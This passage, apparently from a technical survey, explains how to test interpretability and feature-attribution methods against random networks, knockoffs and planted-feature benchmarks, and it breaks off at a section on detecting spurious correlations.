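The efficient test also does not account for where the scores are. If a map highlights a dog's face for the trained network and an equally large piece of carpet for the random one, the two histograms are the same and the result is zero. The smooth test would detect the change. The two revised tests therefore have different weaknesses, and a method that does well on both has stronger support than one that does well on only one.

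### Dead salmon and probes

Researchers have since applied the same comparison to tools for studying the inside of language models. One such tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a film review is positive, from a model's internal activations. If the probe is accurate, researchers often conclude that the model has learned to represent the property.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares this reasoning to reading the dead salmon's brain scan, with a random network in place of the fish. The researchers replace a model's weights with random ones 100 times, train a new probe on each random network, and count how many of these probes match the original probe's accuracy. To calculate the p-value, they add 1 to both this count and the number of random networks, so 100 networks allow a p-value as low as 1/101 (20 would allow 1/21, just below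 0.05).

The first two of the three experiments used the language model BERT, and their random networks kept nothing that BERT had learned. The third used a small model, Pythia-160M, and its random networks kept the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that the model stores for each word or piece of a word.

| What the probe predicts | Compared with guessing | Compared with 100 random networks |
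|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | Much better in every layer | No layer was distinguishable |
| A word's part of speech | Better, with a peak in the middle layers | Only the middle layers were better, by much less |
| A place's latitude and longitude | Much better, even from the embeddings alone | The final layers were better |

The most striking result is for sentiment. Every layer of BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but at the usual 5% threshold, at least five of the 100 random networks must have done as well. This is probably because a random network still gives each word its own characteristic vector. The probe received the average vector of a text, which reflects the words in it, so it could learn from 1,000 labelled examples which words are typical of bad reviews.

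This result does not rule out that BERT has learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the random networks grew towards the later layers, though it never became statistically significant. A task that word counts cannot solve might have separated BERT from the random networks. The researchers give a similar warning about parts of speech, because much of the information about them is already in the embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

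The third experiment shows how the choice of random network changes what the comparison measures. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. Adding random layers reduced this to about 38%, and Pythia's trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. By the final layers, the gap between trained and random networks was about 25 times the typical variation between random networks. Because the random networks kept the trained embeddings, this gap measures what the layers after the embeddings add. Randomising the embeddings too would have tested for everything the model had learned about places.

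The comparison with the salmon is imperfect because the fish's responses were noise, while a probe's accuracy on a random network is real. The researchers measured that accuracy on texts the probe had not seen during training. The activations do contain the information, and the mistake is to credit the network's training for it.

### Why attributions need a different null hypothesis

A probe shows that some information is available inside a network, whether or not the network uses it. An attribution is a claim about which parts of the input affect the output. A probe should do worse on a random network than on a trained one, because the researcher wants to detect something that training put there. An attribution method's maps should change when the network is randomised, but they need not get worse, because the method is supposed to describe whatever network it is applied to.

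Random networks can be a poor baseline for testing whether an attribution method is accurate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests measuring how well a method's scores correlate with the actual effects of interventions, first on the trained network and then on random ones. A perfect method would predict those effects exactly on the trained network and on every random network, since a random network is still a function whose output depends on its inputs. All the random results would equal the observed one, so the p-value would be 1 and a perfect method would fail the test. A random ranking on the same network is a better baseline for accuracy. Random networks are better used to test whether the scores depend on what the network learned.

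### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to express a language model's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry in the dictionary, called a latent, stands for one concept that the model uses. To check this, they often have a second language model describe a latent from the texts that activate it most and then use the description to predict which other texts will activate it. The accuracy of these predictions is the latent's interpretability score.

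In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three randomised versions of each model. One version had new random weights throughout, one kept only its trained embeddings, and one was the model before training began. On the largest model, the interpretability scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped.

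In a further control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's embedding, so that the same word had a different vector every time. Interpretability then fell close to chance. This suggests that the scores depend largely on each word having a consistent vector, which random networks preserve.

However, the latents in the trained and randomised models responded to different things. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across words. In the trained models, the spread increased in the later layers, which suggests more abstract concepts. In the randomised models, most latents continued to respond to only one or a few words. A latent that responds only to the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe and gets a high score, but it reveals little about what the model computes. Adding this measure of spread would have distinguished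 the trained networks from the randomised ones, which the interpretability score could not do.

Earlier studies had more favourable results. One found that interpretability scores clearly separated trained single-layer networks from random ones. This is compatible with the results of Heap and colleagues, who also saw a larger gap in their smallest models. Another earlier study found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. A random network inherits concepts from text because a rare word often corresponds to a specific concept. In chess, no single token represents a concept such as a knight fork, so the network has to compute it.

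Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder has an encoder, which decides which latents are active, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each latent adds to the reconstruction. One baseline fixed the encoder at random values, another fixed the decoder, and a "soft-frozen" baseline let the decoder's directions move only a little from their random starting points. The paper's summary figures are:

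| Test | Random baseline | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a concept from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

In the third test, the researchers alter latents so that, for example, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language of Parisians.

The baselines differed more than the summary suggests. In the editing test, only the soft-frozen autoencoder matched the fully trained one, with scores of up to 0.78. The fully frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 and the frozen encoder 0.63, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 after full training. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. These tests therefore detect some of what autoencoders learn, but they hardly distinguish a fully trained dictionary from one that has stayed close to random.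 Predicting concepts was the weakest test, since even a fully frozen decoder matched the trained one at 0.70 in one setting. Korznikov and colleagues point out that, with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. Three of the four designs reproduced 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The features in this data occurred independently of one another, which is simpler than in a real language model. The researchers present their results as a critique of how autoencoders are evaluated, not of autoencoders themselves.

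The difference between 0.87 and 0.90 is meaningful only if it is larger than the variation from scoring the same autoencoder repeatedly. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one autoencoder five times with different random seeds. Two interpretability scores had to differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be reliable, and two scores for predicting a concept from one latent had to differ by about 0.035. By this rough guide, the 0.03 gap in interpretability is real but small, while the 0.03 gap in concept prediction could be noise. These thresholds come from a different autoencoder and would be larger if they included the variation from retraining it.

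Chanin also found that some scores get worse as an autoencoder trains. One benchmark trains a classifier on deliberately biased data, such as data in which all doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers remove the latents linked to it. At the benchmark's standard setting, the score fell during training for two of the four autoencoders that Chanin followed. A fully trained autoencoder could therefore score lower than a barely trained one, even if the fully trained one had better latents.

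## Testing one feature at a time against uninformative replacements

The comparisons so far evaluate an attribution method as a whole. A user may instead want to know whether a particular patch, word or column matters more than an uninformative substitute would. Statisticians have developed tests that check one feature at a time and limit the share of false discoveries. Most of these tests don't need an attribution method, although an attribution can supply the score they use.

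### Replacing part of a single input

Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, replace part of an input with values that could plausibly occur there given the rest. These values come from a distribution Q(X_S | X₋S), where X_S is the feature or group of features under test and X₋S is everything else. The replacements depend only on the other features, so they add no information to them. The Interpretability Randomization Test (IRT) works as follows:

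1. Choose the features or groups to test and a statistic of the output, such as the probability of the predicted class.
2. Compute the statistic t for the real input.
3. For each feature or group, draw K replacements from Q, leave the rest of the input alone, and compute the statistic each time.
4. Calculate the p-value as in the earlier randomisation tests, by counting the replacements with a statistic of at least t.
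5. Correct the p-values for the number of features tested.

The null hypothesis is that t comes from the same distribution as the replaced inputs' statistics.

The correction in the last step controls the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false discoveries among all discoveries:

FDR = E[false discoveries / max(discoveries, 1)]

As Barber and Candès (2014) explain in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, a researcher who makes 100 discoveries with the false discovery rate held at 10% can expect at most about 10 of them to be false. The guarantee holds on average over repeated experiments, so the share of false discoveries in any one experiment can be higher. The usual correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, sorts the N p-values and finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most k × α/N, where α is the target rate. It then counts the k features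 with the smallest p-values as discoveries.

This makes the IRT computationally demanding. With 1,000 features and a target of 10%, a single discovery needs a p-value of 0.0001, which requires at least 9,999 draws. For images and text, each draw requires running a large generative model.

The IRT also tests a feature's value in one input, not the model's general reliance on that feature. Suppose the output is 10x₁, and x₁ is standard normal and independent of the other features. If x₁ = 2.5, only 0.6% of replacements produce an output as high, so the test identifies x₁ as important. If x₁ = 0.5, 31% do, so the test doesn't identify x₁ as important, even though the model uses no other feature. If Q is correct and the inputs come from the same population, even a heavily used feature will get a p-value of 0.05 or less on only 5% of inputs. The test is best at finding content that is unexpected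 in its surroundings, such as an animal where Q would usually put grass.

### Shadow features and knockoffs

Another approach adds uninformative features to the data before training. Boruta, a feature-selection program, copies every column of a table and shuffles the values within each copy. It trains a random forest on the real columns and the shuffled copies, called shadow features, and records a hit for each real column with a higher importance score than the best shadow feature. After many repetitions, it keeps the columns with more hits than coin flips would produce. The random columns that Hameed and colleagues added to their data served a similar purpose.

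Shuffling a column breaks its links with both the label and the other columns. Suppose that x₁ determines the label and that x₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁ but no other connection to the label. A score based on association will be far higher for x₂ than for its shadow, which is unrelated to everything. This result is sensible if the goal is to find informative features, but x₂ is a false discovery if the goal is to find features that add information to the rest.

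Barber and Candès designed knockoffs for the second purpose. Their original version applied to linear models, and Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, extended it to any relation between features and label. Valid knockoffs must have two properties:

- Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged.
- Once the real features are known, the knockoffs carry no information about the label. Building them without looking at the label guarantees this.

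The knockoff of x₂ therefore also has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. If x₂ adds no information about the label, it and its knockoff are equally likely to get the higher score.

The researcher scores all the features and knockoffs together, for instance by the size of their weights in a single model trained on both. A global attribution would also do, provided that swapping two columns simply swaps their scores. For each feature, W is its own score minus its knockoff's score. Among features that add nothing, the signs of W behave like independent coin flips, so about as many of them will have W ≥ t as W ≤ −t. The number of features with W ≤ −t therefore estimates the number of false discoveries at threshold t. The version called knockoff+ takes the smallest t for which

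(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

where q is the target false discovery rate. Suppose that ten features have the W values 9, 8, 7, 5, 4, 3, −2, 1.5, −1 and 0.5, and that q is 20%.

| Threshold t | Features with W ≥ t | Features with W ≤ −t | Estimated share of false discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1/5 = 20% |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 1/6 = 17% |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 2/6 = 33% |
| 1.5 | 7 | 1 | 2/7 = 29% |
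| 1 | 7 | 2 | 3/7 = 43% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 3/8 = 38% |

The threshold is 3, so the researcher selects six features. Without the added 1, the threshold would be 1.5 and a seventh feature would qualify, but Barber and Candès prove exact control of the false discovery rate only with the 1 included. The added 1 also means that knockoff+ selects either at least 1/q features or none. With q at 10%, it would select none here, because even eight positive values and no negative ones would give an estimate of 12.5%.

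The method can still find more than older analyses. Candès and colleagues applied knockoffs to genetic data on Crohn's disease and made twice as many discoveries as the original study.

Burns and colleagues borrowed this threshold for their One-Shot Feature Test (OSFT), which needs less computation because it draws one replacement per feature instead of thousands. It subtracts the replaced input's statistic from the real input's and applies the knockoff threshold to the differences. They prove that this controls the false discovery rate when the features or the test statistics are independent. Replacements drawn separately are generally not valid knockoffs, however. For example, if two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.8 and the tester draws each replacement from the other real feature, the two replacements have a correlation of only 0.8³, or 0.51, while valid knockoffs would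 need 0.8. Neighbouring image patches and words are rarely independent, so the test is only approximate in the applications that motivated it.

### Using the labels of a whole test set

Tests that use labels can measure whether a feature generally helps the model predict. In *The Holdout Randomization Test*, Tansey, Veitch and colleagues (2018) measure a trained model's error on held-out data, replace one feature throughout with random draws that depend on the other features, and measure the error again. Repeating this gives a p-value for each feature, under the null hypothesis that the feature adds no information about the label once the others are known. The draws must be realistic, which *Significance tests of feature relevance for a black-box learner* (2021) criticises as a strong assumption.

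Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn (2026), in *AICO*, avoid it by masking the feature with a fixed reference value, usually its mean in the training data. For a categorical feature, they use the most common value other than the real one. On each test example i, the feature's effect is the loss that its real value prevents:

Δᵢ = L(f(xᵢ with the feature masked), yᵢ) − L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where L is a loss such as the squared error. The test statistic n₊ is the number of examples with Δᵢ > 0. The null hypothesis is that the median effect is zero or negative. If it is exactly zero, n₊ follows the distribution of heads in N fair coin flips. With 100 test examples and a 5% error rate, the test declares the feature significant if n₊ is at least 59. If n₊ is 58, it does so about one time in four, at random, which brings the error rate to exactly 5%.

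The guarantee requires the effects to be independent draws from a continuous distribution with a single median, measured on data not used in training. It does not depend on the type of model or the distribution of the features.

In a simulation with 19 features, of which 12 affected the outcome, Giesecke and colleagues trained 1,000 networks on 10,000 examples each and tested them on 5,000 more. AICO and three competing tests found all 12 features every time. At the 5% level, AICO flagged the seven useless features in 1.7% of cases, the holdout randomisation test in 5.1%, a related permutation test in 6.4%, and a test that retrains the model without each feature in 10.3%. A 5% test should flag useless features about 5% of the time, as the holdout randomisation test did. AICO's rate was lower, probably because a network slightly overfits to useless features, so masking them tends to improve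 its predictions and the median effect is below zero. AICO was also more than a thousand times faster than the other tests in the paper's timing comparison.

AICO tests the median effect, so it can miss a feature that matters greatly on a minority of examples. If a feature lowers the loss by 10 on 40% of examples and raises it by 0.1 on the rest, the average reduction is 3.94 but the median is −0.1, and AICO will not detect the feature. The source tag on a fifth of the horse pictures might be a real example, although the result would depend on how the tester masked it.

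A large test set causes the opposite problem, because even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. In AICO's test on data from 30,000 Taiwanese credit card customers, nine of 23 variables were significant at the 1% level for an ensemble of models that predicted default. Six described past payments, and the others were marital status, sex and age. The p-value for marital status was below one in ten billion, but its median effect was 0.002, compared with 0.150 for the strongest payment variable. A small p-value shows only that an effect is unlikely to be due to chance, so the median is needed to judge whether the effect is large enough to matter.

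### Two nearly identical features

Each test in this section replaces a feature in one of two ways. Marginal replacement ignores the other features and draws on the feature's overall distribution. AICO, for example, uses the mean. The IRT and the holdout randomisation test use conditional replacement, which allows only values that are plausible given the other features. The choice matters only if the features are related, as with the two ways of hiding features for Shapley values. If two features are nearly identical, marginal and conditional replacement can give opposite results.

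Let x₁ and x₂ be standard normal with a correlation of 0.99. The label equals x₁, but the model has learned f = x₂, which gives a mean squared error of 0.02. The table shows the effect of replacing x₂ with a random draw, and the result AICO would give if it masked x₂ with the corresponding mean.

| Replacement for x₂ | Mean squared error after a random draw | Share of examples with a positive AICO effect |
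|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 2.00 | 91% |
| Conditional on x₁ | 0.02 | 4.5% |

Marginal replacement makes the error 100 times larger, so x₂ would be highly significant under AICO. Conditional replacement leaves the error unchanged because x₁ is enough to reconstruct x₂ almost perfectly, so AICO would detect no significant effect.

Both verdicts are correct. The marginal test shows that the model depends on x₂ and would fail if that input broke. The conditional test shows that x₂ adds no information about the label beyond what x₁ provides. Someone auditing a hiring model for direct use of an applicant's sex would need the marginal test, because a conditional test could miss that use merely because other columns reveal the applicant's sex. A biologist looking for genes that add information beyond their neighbours would need the conditional test.

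Candès and colleagues give a more extreme example. Let x₂ record only whether x₁ is positive, and let the probability of the label depend on x₁ + x₂. The coefficient of x₂ in the true formula is 1, but x₂ is still null in their sense because x₁ determines it.

Tests that use conditional replacement still count suppressors as important, because a suppressor adds information about the label once the other features are known. In the earlier example with two microphones, replacing the noise reading x₂ with a draw that fits x₁ lowers accuracy from 100% to about 78%, close to the 76% after an independent draw. Finding only the features that are informative by themselves requires a third kind of test, which checks each feature's association with the label separately. This test misses features that are informative only in combination. If the label records whether exactly one of two fair coins landed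 heads, neither coin is associated with the label, although together they determine it.

Marginal replacement creates combinations of feature values that are rare in the training data. In the AICO simulation, two of the seven useless features had a correlation of 0.85 with each other. Over 2,000 further runs with a million training examples each, AICO flagged these two 117 and 118 times, and none of the other five more than twice. Giesecke and colleagues attribute the excess partly to unreliable extrapolation. The counts fell to 0 and 1 when they replaced each continuous feature with a mean that depended on the other features and also averaged the outputs of three networks. Because they made both changes together, the counts do not show how much each one helped.

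Conditional replacement requires a good model of how the features depend on one another, which can be as hard to build as the predictive model. Candès and colleagues argue that researchers sometimes know enough to build one, for example when they control the features in a genetic experiment or have plenty of unlabelled data. Even with a perfect model, the test has little power to distinguish between nearly identical features. If two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.99, the swapping rule means that at least one of them must have a correlation of 0.98 or more with its own knockoff, so that feature and its knockoff will usually get similar scores.

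A tester can avoid that problem by replacing the near-copies together, since the IRT accepts groups of features. In the example with f = x₂, replacing x₁ and x₂ as a pair raises the error to 2.00 even under conditional replacement. However, this result does not show which of the two the model uses.

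## Planting features whose importance is known

An experimenter who controls the training data can create the missing ground truth by planting a feature and assigning labels so that no model can be accurate without using it. A good attribution method should then highlight the planted feature.

### Random labels and an inserted artefact

Adding a watermark to every picture of one class does not guarantee that a model will use it, because the model may recognise the class from the original content instead. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this weakness in an earlier benchmark, which placed dogs and birds on backgrounds that matched the label perfectly. A model trained on these images could be accurate using either the background or the animal alone, yet the benchmark's designers expected a correct map to highlight only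 the background.

Zhou and colleagues therefore first weaken the link between the images and their labels. In a task with two classes, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A model that uses only the original content then has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). With r = 0.5 the labels are random, so the limit is 50%. They then change each image in a way that depends on its new label, for instance by adding a watermark to every image now labelled positive. A model that classifies 95% of 200 new images correctly must be using the watermark, since the probability of reaching that accuracy by chance is less than 1 in 10⁴⁰.

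The region where attribution counts as correct must include every pixel that any of the changes could affect. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A model can recognise a negative image by the missing watermark at the top, so a map that highlights the empty top edge may be right.

### The region's share of the area as a baseline

The score is the share of the attribution that falls inside this region:

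share = Σ |sᵢ| over the pixels in the region / Σ |sᵢ| over all pixels

For a nearly perfect model trained with r = 0.5, Zhou and colleagues expect a share close to 100%. A random map also scores above zero. If its scores are independent draws from one distribution, all D pixels have the same expected share. The shares add up to 1, so each pixel's expected share is 1/D, and a region of k pixels has an expected share of k/D, the fraction of the image it covers.

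Zhou and colleagues collected photographs of easily confused bird species and trained 100 networks with r = 0.5. Each network had to detect one of five artefacts: a blurred periphery, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colours, a stripe of noise or a watermark. About 70 of the networks were more than 95% accurate. The researchers tested gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME, and none consistently came close to 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69% where the region covered 40% of the image. A random map would have scored 40%, so SHAP got about halfway from chance to a perfect score.

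The share should also have grown during training as the networks learned to rely on the artefact, but it grew consistently only for SHAP with the watermark. The maps tended to detect a watermark's presence better than its absence, although both were equally informative.

For text, Zhou and colleagues randomly labelled beer reviews as positive or negative, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. They tested attention weights, which set the proportions in which a network combines its representations of the words. The network was more than 97% accurate, but the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. Their average share of attention over 11 training runs was 10.3%. In this network, each word's representation also contains information about the surrounding words, so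 the network can get information about an article from the representation of a neighbouring word. The low share is therefore evidence against attention as a guide to important words, but it does not show that the network made no use of the articles.

The target of 100% is questionable for some of the image artefacts. Zhou and colleagues say that pixels outside the region cannot contribute to the high accuracy, but those pixels can act as suppressors. For example, some photographs are dark anyway, so a network that has to detect a darkened centre may compare the centre with its surroundings. A faithful map would then put some of its attribution outside the region. Such a comparison is less plausible for a watermark with black and white lettering, which a network can recognise without it.

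### Tetrominoes and edge filters

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) generates whole images instead of altering photographs. Each image contains a T, an L or both on a noisy background. Each shape is a tetromino, made of four square blocks. One of the four tasks is linear and the other three are nonlinear. The last column of the table gives the area share for the benchmark's smaller version, where images have 8 × 8 pixels and each shape covers four of them.

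| Task | What determines the label | Expected share for a random map |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | A T at the top left or an L at the bottom right, added to the background | 12.5% |
| Multiplicative | The same shapes, multiplied with the background | 12.5% |
| Moving shapes | A T or an L in any position, rotated in steps of 90 degrees | 6.25% |
| XOR | Whether the T and the L are both added or both subtracted, or one of each | 12.5% |

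In the linear and multiplicative tasks, the answer key includes both positions, because a missing T is as informative as a present L. The background is white noise, smoothed noise or an ImageNet photograph. Smoothing correlates neighbouring pixels, which creates suppressors around the shape. The benchmark counts attribution to these suppressors as an error, so it tests whether a method finds informative features rather than the features the model depends on.

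The researchers tested 16 attribution methods on linear, fully connected and convolutional models with at least 80% accuracy. Their baselines were a random map, two edge filters and the image itself used as a map. Popular methods often failed to do significantly better than the random map and the edge filters. On smoothed noise, the Laplace edge filter beat nearly all the attribution methods in the XOR and moving-shape tasks. No method was best throughout, and models with similar accuracy could have maps of very different quality.

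An edge filter easily finds a sharp shape on a smooth background, so an attribution method can lose to the filter and still carry information about the model. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, show that this comparison depends heavily on the planted shape. Their method, PatternLocal, extends the Pattern method to non-linear models by applying it to a linear approximation of the model near each image. PatternLocal clearly outperformed other attribution methods on the XOR and moving-shape tasks, but edge filters matched or beat it when the moving shapes were on smoothed noise. The filters lost this advantage on brain scans with artificial lesions, and they failed on example scans where the lesions had no clear edges.

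Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tried to remove the suppressors before training. Whitening is a linear transformation that makes the pixels uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. They tested 16 attribution methods with five whitening or related transformations. Three of the five raised average scores on smoothed noise nearly to the level for white noise, although the gains varied greatly between methods and models. However, each whitened pixel mixes an original pixel with others, so a model can still use the neighbours while the map credits only one pixel. Each transformation also required training a new model, so the better maps do not explain the original model.

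### Answer keys taken from the model

A model may not rely on the features that were planted in the data as important. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) points out that nothing guarantees the model learned what the designer intended. *Position* (2024) adds that a mismatch with the planted features may reveal interesting behaviour by the model.

Some newer benchmarks therefore derive the correct attributions from the model itself. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs datasets with models whose formulas are known and calculates the attributions from the formula, usually with a reference value of zero. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) trains ordinary models on silhouettes of artificial birds and measures importance by removing parts such as the beak, wings or tail.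 A part's true importance is the model's output for the whole bird minus its output for the bird without that part. The training data includes birds with missing parts, so that removing a part doesn't create an unfamiliar input.

They compared six methods on these silhouettes. The AUC in the table measures how well a map's scores separate important pixels from randomly chosen ones, and a random map scores 0.5. The overlap compares the whole map with the true one, and a perfect map scores 1.

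| Method | AUC | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.932 | 0.293 |
| KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP) | 0.848 | 0.342 |
| RISE (averages over random masks) | 0.573 | 0.343 |
| DeepLIFT (compares activations with those for a reference input) | 0.555 | 0.380 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.510 | 0.380 |
| Gradient | 0.500 | 0.378 |

LIME has the best AUC and the worst overlap. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME and KernelSHAP first divide the image into segments, which separate the bird from the background. The high AUC of these two methods therefore reflects locating the bird more than locating the parts that mattered. The bird's silhouette would have been a useful extra baseline. The differences in overlap between methods are small compared with the variation between images, which had a standard deviation of about 0.43 for the three methods with the highest overlap.

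On sequences that trace the birds' outlines, the ranking of the methods changed again. RISE had the best AUC, at 0.709, while KernelSHAP scored 0.500 and two versions of SHAP designed for sequences each scored 0.490.

On tabular data, the gradient's overlap was 0.980, compared with 0.642 for integrated gradients and 0.560 for LIME. But the true importance of a feature in this test was the change in output when that feature fell by one level out of 100. For such a small step, the change is almost exactly proportional to the gradient, so the test and the gradient method compute nearly the same thing.

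### Models that combine several features

Each artefact that Zhou and colleagues insert gives the model a single region to use. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) introduced SMERF, a benchmark in which the model may have to combine several features. Its images are black 64 × 64 pixel squares with up to three white objects in random positions: a letter (A or B), a large box (10 × 10 pixels) and a small box (4 × 4 pixels).

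The researchers choose a rule for the labels. One simple rule gives label 1 if the large box is present. A more complex rule requires both boxes. In another, the label depends on the large box if the small box is present, and on the letter otherwise. Of the 12 possible combinations of objects, the researchers check the trained model's accuracy on each one that the rule covers. Near-perfect accuracy on all of these is good evidence that the model follows the rule.

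For each method, Kim and colleagues measured the shares of attribution on the relevant and irrelevant objects. They counted a share above 50% on the relevant objects as a success. For two rules that each involved a single object, most methods succeeded on average, but gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation did not. Adding irrelevant objects to an image lowered the share on the relevant one, although the rule had not changed.

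The other five rules involved several objects. For these, only one version of layer-wise relevance propagation succeeded on every combination that contained both relevant and irrelevant objects, and only under the rule that required both boxes. Integrated gradients highlighted nearly every object under every rule, so a user could not have worked out from the maps which rule a model followed. The methods' performance also dropped from simple to complex rules on two larger networks. When photographs of baseball stadiums replaced the black background, the methods' worst results became worse.

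A map that highlights every white pixel would pass some of the tests, even though the 50% threshold looks strict for a large box that covers only 2.4% of the image. In an image with both boxes and no letter, this map puts 100/116, or 86%, of its attribution on the large box. It therefore passes if the model uses only the large box and fails if the model uses only the small one, although it contains no information about the model. Kim and colleagues included an edge detector as well as a random map among their baselines, which helps to identify maps that pass this way.

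### A faithful map that gets a low score

A model known to use a planted feature may use only part of it. Suppose a watermark uniformly brightens a square of 20 × 20 pixels by 50 grey levels, always in the same place in a 100 × 100 image. The model adds up the values of the 20 pixels just inside the square's left edge and subtracts those of the 20 pixels just outside. On a smooth photograph, the result is about 1,000 with the watermark and about 0 without it, so the model is accurate.

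The correct gradient map has a score of 1 for the 20 pixels inside the edge, −1 for the 20 outside, and 0 everywhere else. Only 50% of its attribution falls inside the square, instead of the required 100%. A map that highlights the whole square gets 100%, although the model ignores 380 of the 400 highlighted pixels. The benchmark therefore ranks the wrong map first, although both maps score well above the 4% expected from a random map.

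Extending the answer key by one pixel on each side would raise the faithful map's share to 100%, but it would not help much with scores that reward covering the whole shape. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses cosine similarity with the shape's mask, which would be 0.16 for the faithful map and 1 for the filled square if the key were the original square. XAI-TRIS reports a similar effect in one of its scores, which measures how far attribution must move to match the key. A map of a shape's outline scored lower than a map of only some of its pixels. XAI-TRIS therefore also reports the share of attribution on the shape, which doesn't penalise a map for highlighting only part of the shape.

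Domeniconi and colleagues planted circles, squares and triangles on busy picture-book backgrounds, with the same mix of backgrounds for every class. They argue that any attribution to the background is an error, because the background does not predict the class. But only some of their shapes are filled. To recognise an empty circle, a model may need to look at the background inside it, and attribution to that area would count as an error if the key covered only the drawn line.

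### From planted features to natural ones

A high score may reflect how visible the planted feature is. When Zhou and colleagues increased the watermark's font size from 7 to 15 pixels, the share of attribution that SHAP gave it tended to rise. None of the five methods was reliable for artefacts users would overlook, which are the ones they most need help with. The random map doesn't control for visibility. Clark and colleagues found that a watermark stood out even in maps for models that had never seen one in training. A better control uses the same images with a second model that has learned to ignore the mark. If the mark gets 69% of the attribution when the model uses it and 60% when the model does not, only 9 percentage points can be due to the model's use of it.

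Planted features are also mostly local. An ordinary classifier may rely on lighting, colour balance or texture across the whole image. If an experimenter planted such a feature, the correct region would be the entire image and every map would get a share of 100%, so the score cannot test methods on such features.

A network trained on coin-flip labels also learns nothing about birds, whereas a model trained on natural data typically combines many clues. Zhou and colleagues came closer to the natural case by raising r, which leaves the original content partly informative. Using Shapley values for the model's accuracy, they derive that a perfect classifier should give the artefact a share of at least 1.5 − r, or 70% when r = 0.8. Many maps gave it a smaller share. However, the bound applies to accuracy over a whole dataset, whereas a map's share is a sum of the absolute scores of single pixels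 in one image, so even exact Shapley values for the pixels need not satisfy the bound.

Kim and colleagues suggest that results on simple artificial images are roughly an upper bound on how well a method will do in practice. The lower scores on stadium photographs support this, but the methods may rank differently in practice, as the edge filters' results on tetrominoes and brain lesions show. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before using a method to inspect a real model, researchers train models that are guaranteed to use a known feature and check that the method highlights it. This test is most informative when the planted feature resembles the suspected artefact in size, contrast and position. If the method misses such a feature, an unremarkable map of the real model is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the artefact.

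## Whether attributions reveal spurious correlations

In a planted-feature benchmark, the researcher knows which feature the model uses and checks whether the attribution map highlights it. An auditor starts with a map that highlights, for example, a hospital tag, and has to decide whether the model relies on the tag. A method that highlights tags whether or not the model relies on them can do well in the benchmark but can't help the auditor decide.

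### The task and its two errors

The auditor has a trained model and its attribution maps, and must decide whether the model relies on a spurious feature. They may or may not know in advance which feature to suspect.

A fair test of this task needs a definition of reliance that does not depend on maps. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define it by an experiment. Let j be the class that went with the feature in training. Take images that lack the feature and that the model does not assign to class j, add the feature, and count how often the prediction changes to j:

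spurious score = P(prediction is j after adding the feature | prediction was not j before)

They call a model reliant if its score is above 0.85. A normal model has a score below 0.1 for every class and every feature tested.

The auditor can miss a real reliance or raise a false alarm about a model that has none. A study with only reliant models can measure misses but not false alarms. If 10 of 100 hospital models rely on a tag, a method that highlights the tag in all 100 misses nothing, but an auditor who trusts it will be wrong about 90 models. Measuring false alarms requires a control model trained on data with no link between the tag and the diagnosis, and the control and reliant models must process the same tagged images.

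### Early tests with maps and people

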